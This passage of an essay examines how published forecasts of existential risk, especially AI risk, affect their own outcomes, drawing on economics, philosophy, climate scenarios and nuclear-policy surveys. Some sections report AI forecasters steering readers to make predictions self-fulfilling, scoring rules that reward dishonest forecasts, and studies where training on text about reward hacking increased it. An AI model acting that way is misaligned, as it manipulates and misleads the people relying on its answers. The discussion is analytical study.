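Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) objects that the 1954 work assumes a forecaster who knows the public's whole reaction, including how far people will believe her. If half the public ignores the forecast of 31%, fewer people take precautions and the risk ends up higher. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) concludes that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

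These difficulties are serious for a central bank, because so many people act on its forecasts, but they matter much less to someone who publishes a p(doom). If publishing 10% instead of 0% lowers the true risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, she can ignore that effect, because her estimate is probably off by more than five points anyway. All the published forecasts together may have had a large effect on governments and companies, but when she makes her own, she can treat the existing ones as part of the evidence.

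Published probabilities may also influence people less than other numbers do. In an American survey experiment, researchers told randomly chosen groups either how much of the public supported each of three policies or how likely each was to pass. The support figures changed people's attitudes to the policies, while the probabilities had no detectable effect. This result counts against assuming that any published probability has a large effect, though people might react more strongly to a 50% chance of human extinction.

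### More than one correct forecast

A curve can touch the diagonal more than once. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper's AI system predicting whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run after publication is

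*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three are fixed points. If the newspaper publishes 10%, few readers withdraw their money and the risk is 10%. If it publishes 90%, most of them rush to the bank and the risk is 90%. Both forecasts would be honest and equally accurate, so the newspaper has to choose between them based on which outcome it wants. It is then partly deciding what will happen, like the chief executive asked to forecast her own company's conduct.

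Palacio-Vera explains when to expect this by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If they hear that a road will be busy, they take another, which pulls the traffic back towards a single level. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Their reactions push the outcome towards one extreme or the other, so a forecaster they fully believe can make her own forecast come true.

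People may respond to forecasts about existential risk as either hermits or trackers. Someone who hears that the risk is high might work on reducing it, and someone who hears that thousands of others are already working on it might not bother. Both are hermits, because their choices make what they heard less likely to hold. A government that will sign a treaty only if it expects other governments to sign is a tracker, so a respected forecast of whether they will sign could help decide the outcome.

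### Forecasting systems that learn from their own effects

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences its own target. For example, a video site that predicts you will like a video shows it to you prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. Machine-learning researchers usually assume instead that a model's predictions don't alter the data it has to predict.

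Engineers usually retrain a model when its predictions go wrong. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model, meaning one that is the best available for the data its own use produces. A forecaster whose warnings reduce the risk can use the same method. If she publishes 40%, the risk becomes 28%. Publishing 28% raises it to 31.6%, publishing 31.6% lowers it to 30.5%, and with further corrections it settles at about 31%. This works because each change in her forecast causes a smaller change in the risk. In the example of the government with an unknown threshold, each point she adds to her forecast removes 1.75 points of risk, so her corrections would overshoot by increasing amounts. She could calculate the fixed point of 21%, but she couldn't find it by trial and error.

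*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a large family of learning methods. Any method whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight also reaches stability.

A learning system can sometimes cope with a sudden jump in risk too. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can pass chosen statistical tests of accuracy, however people react. Suppose the government bans the technology when the forecast reaches 20%, and the ban cuts the risk from 40% to 5%. If the forecaster publishes 19% in about 42% of cases and 20% in the rest, her average forecast is 19.6%, and catastrophes also happen in 19.6% of cases. But the risk is really 40% whenever she says 19%, and 5% whenever she says 20%. Perdomo warns that forecasts which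 pass such tests can still be poor. They would be useless for existential risk, because humanity doesn't get hundreds of attempts over which the errors could average out.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which even a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when predictions affect behavior, you can predict people well either by learning what they do or by steering them into doing something easier to predict.

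### Rewarding the forecaster

Steering becomes a danger when forecasters are paid for accuracy. A common way to score them is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For events that forecasters can't influence, the best strategy is to report your real credence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is generally false for events they can influence. Their bank run is a good illustration:

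| Published forecast | Probability of a run after publication | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The honest forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe and the honest one that probably destroys it get the same score. A forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which is untrue and disastrous for the bank.

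Dishonesty can pay even when there is only one fixed point. If the risk is 0.4 − 0.3*p*, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is about 34%, and the risk after publishing it is about 30%. The forecaster gains by exaggerating slightly, because a smaller risk is easier to predict. In simulations of simple cases, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10%. For events with two outcomes, they were able to design scoring rules that bring the best report as close as you like to a fixed point, provided that the forecaster's influence is limited. They also proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. (No rule of this kind would work for extinction anyway, since nobody would be left to pay the forecaster who predicted it.)

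Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine built to predict anything its customers ask about. A machine trained only to be accurate could end up giving answers that make themselves true, even though nobody designed it to manipulate people. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes one way this could happen without the machine having any concept of itself. Its operators ask a question, then ask it again, and the machine takes its earlier answer into account as a fact about the world. The answer keeps changing until the machine happens on one that stays correct after people have heard it. The operators may be relieved to get a consistent answer, but it could be a harmful one, such as a 90% chance of a bank run that happens because people believe the forecast.

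Whether real systems would learn to influence people through their answers depends on how developers train them. Training can reward influence if developers keep retraining a system on what happened after people read its answers, but not if the system learns only from old records that its answers did not affect.

### Warnings meant to fail

Most warnings are meant to prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient will develop a disease so that doctors can prevent it. The German philosopher Hans Jonas, quoted in Dupuy's *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), said that people make prophecies of doom to stop them coming true. He added that it would be the height of injustice to mock the prophets when the worst doesn't happen, since their mistake may be to their credit.

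The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sees a paradox in prophecies of doom. A prophet has to present the catastrophe as certain in order to prevent it, but listeners who expect the warning to work have little reason to believe it. Dupuy names the paradox after both the philosopher Hans Jonas and the biblical prophet Jonah, whom God ordered to tell the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days. They repented and God spared them. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah had tried to run away from the task because he foresaw that the city would be spared and that he would become a false prophet.

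Dupuy doesn't think more information would help. His lecture *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* discusses European Jews who refused until the very end to believe in the extermination camps. Primo Levi explained their disbelief with an old German saying that things which are not morally possible cannot exist. Dupuy thinks we treat future catastrophes similarly. As long as we picture the future as branching paths, some of which avoid the disaster, we never quite believe in it and don't act urgently enough.

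His remedy is to picture the future as fixed, in what he calls "projected time". He asks us to imagine ourselves after the catastrophe, looking back at what led to it, including how people responded to the prophecy. The prophet then has to find a future that would still come about after he announced it, which is again a fixed point. A catastrophe that people prevent because he announced it can't be one. In a passage quoted by The Philosophical Salon, Dupuy answers that the fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, which he calls a "superposition", a term from quantum mechanics. His example is nuclear deterrence. Nuclear war is part of the future, so both sides are afraid enough for deterrence to have a chance, but they are not bound to destroy each other because the absence of war is part of the future too.

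This special theory of time is ingenious but seems unnecessary, because the paradox arises only if the prophet says that the catastrophe is certain. If he says that the risk is 31%, and that this already allows for the precautions people will take when they hear him, his listeners can believe him and still act. He can also say "if you do nothing, the city will fall", which remains true if they act.

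Dupuy would probably answer that a superposition is not a probability, because he denies that the future contains alternatives. But a government choosing between two precautions has to compare the alternative futures that would follow from each. If it believed that the future was fixed whatever it did, the Idle Argument would apply again, and it would have no reason to take either precaution.

His psychological claim, that people ignore any disaster they consider merely possible, can't be right in general, since millions of people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. It may be closer to the truth for disasters that nobody has experienced, and then it could be tempting to exaggerate. But if people are told that an uncertain disaster is certain and it doesn't happen, for whatever reason, they will be less inclined to believe the next warning.

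### Scoring a disaster that didn't happen

In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the warnings had been a hoax.

The quiet New Year of 2000 was only weak evidence that the Y2K warning was baseless, because a sound warning that people acted on would probably have led to the same result. Suppose you initially thought the warning was as likely to be sound as baseless. If it was sound, the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing a disaster. If it was baseless, no disaster was possible. After the quiet New Year, your confidence that the warning was sound should fall only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 1), or about 49%. If nobody had repaired anything, and a sound warning had meant an 80% chance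 of disaster, the same quiet New Year should have reduced your confidence to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%.

This reasoning could excuse any false alarm, so we need other evidence about what would have happened without the warning. For the year 2000 bug, the evidence is mixed. Programmers found and fixed many real faults, and some that they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared much less than Britain or the United States and also had few serious problems. They may have benefited from software repaired elsewhere, or relied less on old computers, but their experience suggests that the most frightening forecasts were too pessimistic.

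The evidence is much better for the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects us from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. Scientists have since measured the gases declining in the atmosphere and the ozone beginning to recover. In a 2009 NASA simulation in which production kept growing, about two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. The evidence is stronger in this case because the damage had begun before people acted, the chemistry is well understood, and every step from the warning to the recovery was documented.

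Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine deserves little credit for preventing it. People did prevent much of the hunger he expected, largely with new varieties of wheat and rice. But plant breeders had been working on these for years, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of improved wheat seed in 1966, two years before his book came out.

Forecasters could make this kind of judgement easier by saying beforehand what they expect to happen if people ignore the forecast, and which early signs of danger should appear. Otherwise, if no catastrophe happens, someone who forecast one from AI by 2040 can always say in 2041 that the forecast prevented it.

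### Telling people that nobody will slow down

Critics of AI forecasts mostly worry about self-fulfilling ones. The critic who asked how likely you are to say "Zimbabwe" also imagines telling his wife that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She takes this to mean he isn't committed and puts the chance at 14%. That makes him less confident, and the exchange could end in divorce. He thinks it would be better for them to ask each other whether they want to stay married. Similarly, he argues, when the leaders of companies or countries say that their rivals won't slow down in the race to build more capable AI, listeners conclude that those leaders don't intend to slow down either.

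The divorce figures needn't keep climbing. If each increase were half the size of the one before, they would settle at 20%. With AI companies, the result depends on what each company would do if it expected the other to slow down. Suppose two companies each value the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 7 | 4 |

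If *q* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10*q* to the company and racing is worth 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*). It should slow down if *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%. These companies are trackers. Both will race if they believe a forecast that the other has a 40% chance of slowing down, and both will slow down if they believe a forecast of 70%. Pessimistic talk by their leaders could therefore do damage by leading both to race.

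But suppose racing against a rival that slows down is worth 12 instead of 7, because the winner takes the whole market. Racing is then better for the company whatever the value of *q*, so a more hopeful forecast would not change its choice. The companies would need an outside authority to enforce a slowdown. So the critic is right only about leaders who would rather slow down together than win alone. It would be useful for a leader with that preference to say so in public, which she can do without pretending to be confident that her rivals will slow down.

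### Forecasts that AI systems read

Forecasts about AI could affect the systems they describe, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet. A model trained on thousands of predictions that AI will deceive people might learn that AI systems behave this way. The essay *Hyperstition*, written in late 2025 as a response to *AI 2027*, takes this worry seriously but expresses doubt that anybody could keep such ideas out of the training data, or that kind words would make a superintelligence safe.

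In early 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested part of this by training models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The models became more likely to reward hack, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of it. Further training of the usual kind removed the most severe behaviour.

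In 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues trained fairly small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Extra documents about AI systems behaving badly made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests. Extra documents about AI systems behaving well cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into helpful assistants weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

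The worry therefore has some evidence behind it, but both teams used large numbers of documents written for the purpose, so we can't tell from their results what one more published forecast would do. The results also suggest that adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the training data would be a better remedy than silence. Developers choose what they train on, so they can do this much more easily than they can persuade everyone who is worried about AI to stop writing about it.

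### Action or resignation

Research on other dangers gives only limited support to the worry that frightening forecasts make human readers give up. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on messages designed to frighten people, many of them about health. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and the researchers found no type of situation in which the messages reliably backfired. They worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger.

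The results are less encouraging for climate change, which, unlike smoking, a person can't stop alone. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported on an experiment that compared eleven ways of encouraging more than 59,000 people in 63 countries to act on climate change. Gloomy facts about the climate increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most, by about 12%. But none of the eleven methods persuaded people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

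There is less evidence about AI. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, some of whom read headlines saying that AI could destroy humanity. The headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as biased decisions. The experiments did not measure whether people acted on their concerns. For most readers, AI is more like climate change than smoking, so a forecaster who wants her warning to help prevent a catastrophe should probably tell them what they can do as well as how likely the catastrophe is.

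## Conditional forecasts and the choices they assume

A forecaster who wants to tell people what they can do about a risk can publish a conditional forecast for each course of action instead of a single p(doom). These forecasts are more useful than one number for many questions. But they can make a good policy look harmful, and someone still has to estimate which course people will take.

### What Ord's one in six includes

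In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. His highest estimate for a single cause was 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI, followed by 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says his estimate of existential risk allows for people responding to the risks, although people often assume such figures describe what will happen if everyone carries on as now. He thinks the risk is about 1 in 3 if people mostly go on ignoring the dangers while technology becomes more powerful, and he halves this to about 1 in 6 because he expects a response. He compares humanity's position to heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thinks we will probably remove one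 of them, and that we could remove more or less both if we tried hard enough.

| What people do | Ord's risk this century |
|---|---|
| Carry on as now | About 1 in 3 |
| Respond as much as Ord expects | About 1 in 6 |
| Make a really serious effort | Close to zero |

The 1 in 6 is an unconditional forecast, and the other two are conditional. The condition in the bottom row is vague, because "a really serious effort" isn't a named policy and nobody could check whether governments had made one.

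Ord's reasons for expecting a response are separate from his reasons for thinking the risks are large. He expects near misses and other signs of danger that people can't ignore, and he thinks the arguments can persuade almost anyone if presented well. A reader could accept the 1 in 3 but find this too hopeful. If she thinks there is only a 30% chance that people will halve the risk, and that otherwise they will do nothing, her figure should be 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.7 × 1/3, or about 28%. Another reader could reach Ord's 1 in 6 by giving a 50% chance that people will eliminate the risk and a 50% chance that they will do nothing.

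Ord prefers 1 in 6 as his main estimate partly because "business as usual" is hard to define. If spending on AI safety has doubled every two years, business as usual could mean that spending stays at today's level or keeps doubling, and these would lead to very different risks by 2100. An unconditional forecast avoids this problem, although Ord admits that it has to account for whether people will follow his advice.

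Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) read published estimates the opposite way. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, they reviewed 67 estimates and generally assumed that each described a world in which people keep reducing risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect such estimates are too high as forecasts because the estimates leave out future technology and regulation, though economic growth could also make the world more fragile. Anyone who reads Ord's 1 in 6 this way will think he considers our present course half as dangerous as he actually does.

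Ord adds that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, suggests that even this may be too precise. Distinguishing 1 in 3 from 1 in 6 may still be useful, even though the error could be larger than the gap. If Ord has misjudged how dangerous AI is, he has probably misjudged it in both figures, so the ratio between them may be more reliable than either. The post also notes that Ord doesn't make clear whether his 1 in 10 covers people who misuse an obedient AI system, which matters for policy because a government would need different laws to prevent misuse.

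### Asking about policies instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, dislikes p(doom) as much as its critics do. He suggested learning how someone thinks about AI by asking them for the minimum policy necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The answer can be "nothing" if the person thinks we are already safe.

This question gets people talking about causes, but others in the discussion found several problems with it. It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and an American regulator can do much less than a treaty that binds every country. If any one of three policies would be enough, none of them is necessary. Most policies also reduce a risk without eliminating it. Suppose a licensing system would cut the risk of extinction from 40% to 5%. Whether that counts as "preventing extinction" depends on how much risk we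 are willing to accept, so the person answering still needs a conditional probability.

Another suggestion was to ask separately for the risk if somebody builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and for the risk all things considered. The objection was that developers won't be using present techniques by the time they build it. People who expect techniques to improve would give a first figure much higher than the risk they think we face, and others would soon quote it as their real forecast.

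King's post, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists conditional meanings that people already attach to the term, such as the probability that we die shortly after somebody builds AGI. Some forecasters give this figure alongside the probability that anyone builds AGI. Ord's estimate for AI has a similar structure. He puts the probability that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the probability that we then lose control of our future at about 20%, which gives an overall probability of 10%.

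Splitting the number like this helps people find out what they disagree about. But Ord's 20% assumes only that somebody builds AGI, so it still averages over how careful the developers are and what governments make them do. A minister deciding whether to require safety tests would learn very little from it, because she needs forecasts conditional on a policy she could choose.

Those forecasts should also cover every cause of catastrophe that the policy affects. For illustration, a commenter on King's post assumed a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe we could otherwise have avoided and a 15% chance that it prevents one that people or nature would have caused. On those numbers, stopping AI would make humanity less safe overall, even though it would eliminate the risk from AI.

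### When people still need one number

A forecaster cannot condition on every choice, because even ten yes-or-no decisions can combine in 1,024 ways, too many to publish a probability for each. Any forecast short enough to read therefore averages over some choices, and the forecaster has to decide which ones.

A sensible rule is to make a separate forecast for each choice the reader can influence and to average over the rest. A government considering a safety law needs to know the risk with and without the law, each averaged over what other countries might do. Someone who cannot influence any of these choices and only wants to decide how much to save for old age can use the unconditional forecast.

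Beard and colleagues give the need to set priorities as another reason for wanting a single figure. A foundation dividing its money between pandemics and AI needs to know how large each risk will be, given what everyone else will do. If it used business-as-usual figures, it might spend heavily on a danger that governments were about to deal with anyway.

A policy's worth also depends on the size of the risk. Halving a 10% risk lowers it by 5 percentage points, while halving a 0.1% risk lowers it by 0.05 points. Knowing only that a policy "halves the risk" therefore isn't enough to tell whether it justifies its cost.

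### Seeing a halt and imposing one

Conditional forecasts can also mislead in a subtler way. Suppose that, as far as anyone knows, the danger from advanced AI is equally likely to be high or low. Governments will probably halt development if the danger is high, because there will be alarming incidents, but probably not if it is low.

| | Danger is high | Danger is low |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
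| Probability of a halt | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of catastrophe without a halt | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Probability of catastrophe with a halt | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A halt reduces the risk whether the danger is high or low. A forecaster calculates the risk given that a halt happens and given that it doesn't. The probability of high danger and a halt is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of low danger and a halt is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the total probability of a halt is 0.45.

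P(catastrophe given a halt) = (0.4 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.18

P(catastrophe given no halt) = (0.1 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.02) / 0.55 ≈ 0.11

Both forecasts are correct, but they don't show that halting AI makes catastrophe more likely. In this example, eight out of nine government halts happen when the danger is high, so a halt is a sign of high danger. Similarly, people who have just had heart surgery are more likely to die of heart disease than people who haven't, but that is no reason to refuse the operation.

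To find the effect of a halt, we have to consider an intervention, which means setting a course of action from outside rather than observing that somebody took it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there is a halt. The result gives us no information about the danger, so the probability that the danger is high stays at 0.5.

P(catastrophe if a halt is imposed) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.105

P(catastrophe if a halt is prevented) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.26

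So imposing a halt cuts the risk from 26% to 10.5%, although we see a higher risk in cases with a halt than in cases without one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The relevant figures depend on whether you are observing or deciding, and on what you already know. Someone who can only watch the news starts with an overall risk of about 14% and should raise it to 18% on hearing that governments have halted AI. A government deciding whether to order a halt should compare 10.5% with 26% if it has no evidence about the danger, or 20% with 50% if it has already seen alarming incidents and knows that the danger is high.

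To get the unconditional forecast, you have to average the observed figures: 0.45 × 0.18 + 0.55 × 0.11 ≈ 0.14. Averaging the figures for an imposed halt and a prevented one would give 0.45 × 0.105 + 0.55 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19, which is too high because halts tend to happen where they do the most good. A table of courses and risks, like the earlier one for a race, cautious development and a halt, can therefore be used both to forecast the risk and to choose a course only if the course people take is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

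Ord's estimates probably don't meet that condition. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if the risks are large, this will become more obvious and people will react. So if people never react, the risks may have been small. His 1 in 3 makes most sense as an estimate of the risk under an intervention that somehow kept people carrying on as now, however bad the signs were.

Betting markets can mislead in the same way. In a market conditional on a halt, people bet on whether a catastrophe will happen, and they get their money back if there is no halt. With the numbers above, a ticket that pays $1 after a catastrophe should trade at 18 cents in the market for a halt and 11 cents in the market for no halt, assuming traders expect to survive to collect. A government that chose the policy with the lower price would let development continue.

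### Asking experts about nuclear policies

Forecasters can't run randomized trials of global halts and treaties, but they can ask people to imagine that a policy has been imposed and to ignore whatever its adoption would reveal about the world. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) did this for nuclear war in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute.

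The main question in a survey of 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters was how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while the median in a sample of the public was 10%. A war that killed 10 million people would fall far short of an existential catastrophe, but it would depend on human choices in much the same way.

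The first survey, in the spring of 2024, asked about events that might happen before 2030. For each event, participants gave its probability, then the risk of a nuclear catastrophe if it happened and if it didn't. The median expert put the probability that China invades Taiwan at 25%, and thought that an invasion would multiply the risk by 2.3. On those figures, the risk would be 11.5% after an invasion, so it has to be about 2.8% without one for the average to come out at 5%. (Combining medians like this is only a rough guide, because they may come from different people.)

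Williams and colleagues warn that these answers don't measure the effect of the events. A participant might lower her forecast on hearing of an arms control agreement between Russia and the United States because she took it as a sign that relations had improved, even if she thought the agreement itself would make no difference.

The second survey, that summer, asked about policies. This time participants had to consider only a policy's effects, not what its adoption would indicate about the state of the world. They also estimated the probability that governments would adopt the policy within the next three years.

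| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Probability of adoption, experts | Probability of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews to prevent accidental or mistaken use | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Limits on risky AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratifying the nuclear test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
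| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | Not asked | Not asked |

This is close to what critics of p(doom) have been asking for. The median expert thinks six fairly ordinary policies would halve the risk, but governments probably won't adopt any given one of them. You couldn't learn either from the 5%. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which summarises a later article on the surveys, adds that participants attached less importance to some of the most widely discussed proposals, including a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

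The unconditional risk still matters to anyone deciding what to fund. Participants estimated how much $500 million for a campaigning charity would raise each policy's chance of being adopted. For the communications network, the median estimate rose from 15% to 25% among experts and from 10% to 18% among superforecasters. The median expert thought the network would remove 0.85 percentage points of risk, so the grant would remove roughly 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 points. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008 points. The grant would remove about ten times as much risk on the experts' figures, mainly because they think a nuclear catastrophe is five times as likely to begin with.

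Participants found conditional forecasts difficult, even though the typical participant spent nine hours on the surveys. If an event would raise the risk, learning that it won't happen should lower it, but some participants put the risk above their overall forecast whether or not the event happened. Williams and colleagues dropped forecasts that were inconsistent in this way or that contradicted the participant's written reasons. They dropped fewer than 5% of all the forecasts, but at least one from 50 of the 151 participants.

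It is also hard to know whether people can separate what a policy causes from what it reveals just by following a survey's instructions. Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true. If governments don't build the communications network, we will never find out whether it would have cut the risk by 25%. Even if they build it and there is no war, that will be weak evidence of its effect, since the experts expected no war anyway.

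### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists argued about whether to put probabilities on human choices long before p(doom) became a popular term. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. The researchers used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about factors such as population, economic growth and technology. None of the scenarios included new policies to limit climate change. The researchers said that it was not possible to assign a likelihood to any of them.

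The following year, the IPCC used these scenarios to project that the world would warm by between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, complained that readers could not tell whether 5.8°C was a serious possibility or a remote one. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises his side's argument that if experts don't provide probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably invent their own, without the techniques experts use to control known biases.

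Some modellers had already assigned probabilities by treating 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. This is an arbitrary forecast, even though it looks neutral. If the IPCC had included ten more scenarios with high emissions, the same method would have predicted more warming.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. Both men knew the subject well and were very worried about the danger, and Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. They raised the objection from human choice. Emissions depend on what people decide about energy, children and government, and they did not think scientists could assign probabilities to these decisions as they do to physical quantities.

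Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) made a fuller case against probabilities in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They said climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the results. They feared that officials would trust whichever probabilities suited their politics, and would treat a number that summarised somebody's assumptions as a fact about the future.

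They propose instead starting from the available policies and looking for one that does reasonably well across a wide range of scenarios. Analysts then work out how likely the bad scenarios would have to be before a different policy became better. In the invented example of the AI halt, a halt removes 30 percentage points of risk if the danger is high and 1 point if it is low. Suppose a government would accept a halt if the expected reduction were at least 5 points. If *p* is the probability that the danger is high, a halt is worthwhile when 0.30*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) is at least 0.05, or when *p* is at least about 14%. Ministers who put *p* at 20%, 50% and 90% can therefore all vote for the halt without settling their disagreement.

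This method is a good way to make decisions when people can't agree on a probability, and nobody has to forecast whether there will be a halt. It still relies on probability, because somebody has to judge whether *p* is above 14%. Lempert and colleagues accept that their method involves subjective judgements, such as which scenarios to include, and that the traditional approach is probably better when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once.

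Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, took a position between the two camps. They called the uncertainty that comes from human choice "reflexive" because people act on the information forecasters give them. They thought this behaviour was largely impossible to predict, but recommended combining scenarios for what people do with conditional probabilities for the rest. Simon's argument that a correct public forecast can exist doesn't really solve this problem, since nobody knows how governments will react to climate forecasts for the next hundred years.

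In 2003, Mort Webster and colleagues at MIT, who were on Schneider's side, published forecasts that were useful to both camps. They estimated a 1 in 40 chance that the world would warm by more than 4.9°C by 2100 if governments did not restrict emissions, and a 1 in 40 chance that it would warm by more than 3.2°C under strict limits. They put probabilities on economic growth and technology, which depend on millions of private choices, but not on which policy governments would choose.

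The dispute resumed over RCP8.5, the highest scenario in the IPCC's next set. Researchers published it in 2011, and later updated it as SSP5-8.5, without assigning it a probability. Many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual" and reported its effects as what would happen if governments did nothing. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the scenario required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%. Both claims could be true, because the scenarios differed very little in their early years.

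*Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the scenarios, which have no assigned probabilities, with simulations that do, from four different models of the economy and climate. The results suggest that SSP5-8.5 is unlikely for the second half of the century. In 2021 the IPCC also described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, though it didn't give a number.

This episode is strong evidence for Schneider's prediction. The scenario's designers refused to say how likely it was, and readers supplied a probability that was much too high. Grubler and Nakicenovic could fairly reply that nobody should have read a scenario as a forecast. They could add that the highest scenario became unlikely partly because of decisions and inventions that nobody could have known about in 2001, such as the policies that helped make solar power cheap. But an expert in 2001 could still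 have given it a low or moderate probability and revised that as evidence came in.

Researchers have since gone further than Webster and forecast policy as well. In 2017 the statistician Adrian Raftery and colleagues projected emissions from past trends in population, income and the carbon intensity of each country's economy, and found a 5% chance that warming would stay below 2°C by 2100. A few years later, the research institute Resources for the Future asked a small panel of experts to forecast emissions to 2300, including expected changes in climate policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency used those forecasts in 2023 when it estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. The agency had little alternative to relying on forecasts of nearly three centuries of human decisions, because the damage done by an extra tonne depends on how much everyone else emits.

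Such forecasts can change a lot in a short time. The United Nations publishes probabilities for the world's future population, which depends heavily on whether people choose to have children. In about ten years, it raised its estimate of the probability that the population will peak this century from around 30% to 80%.

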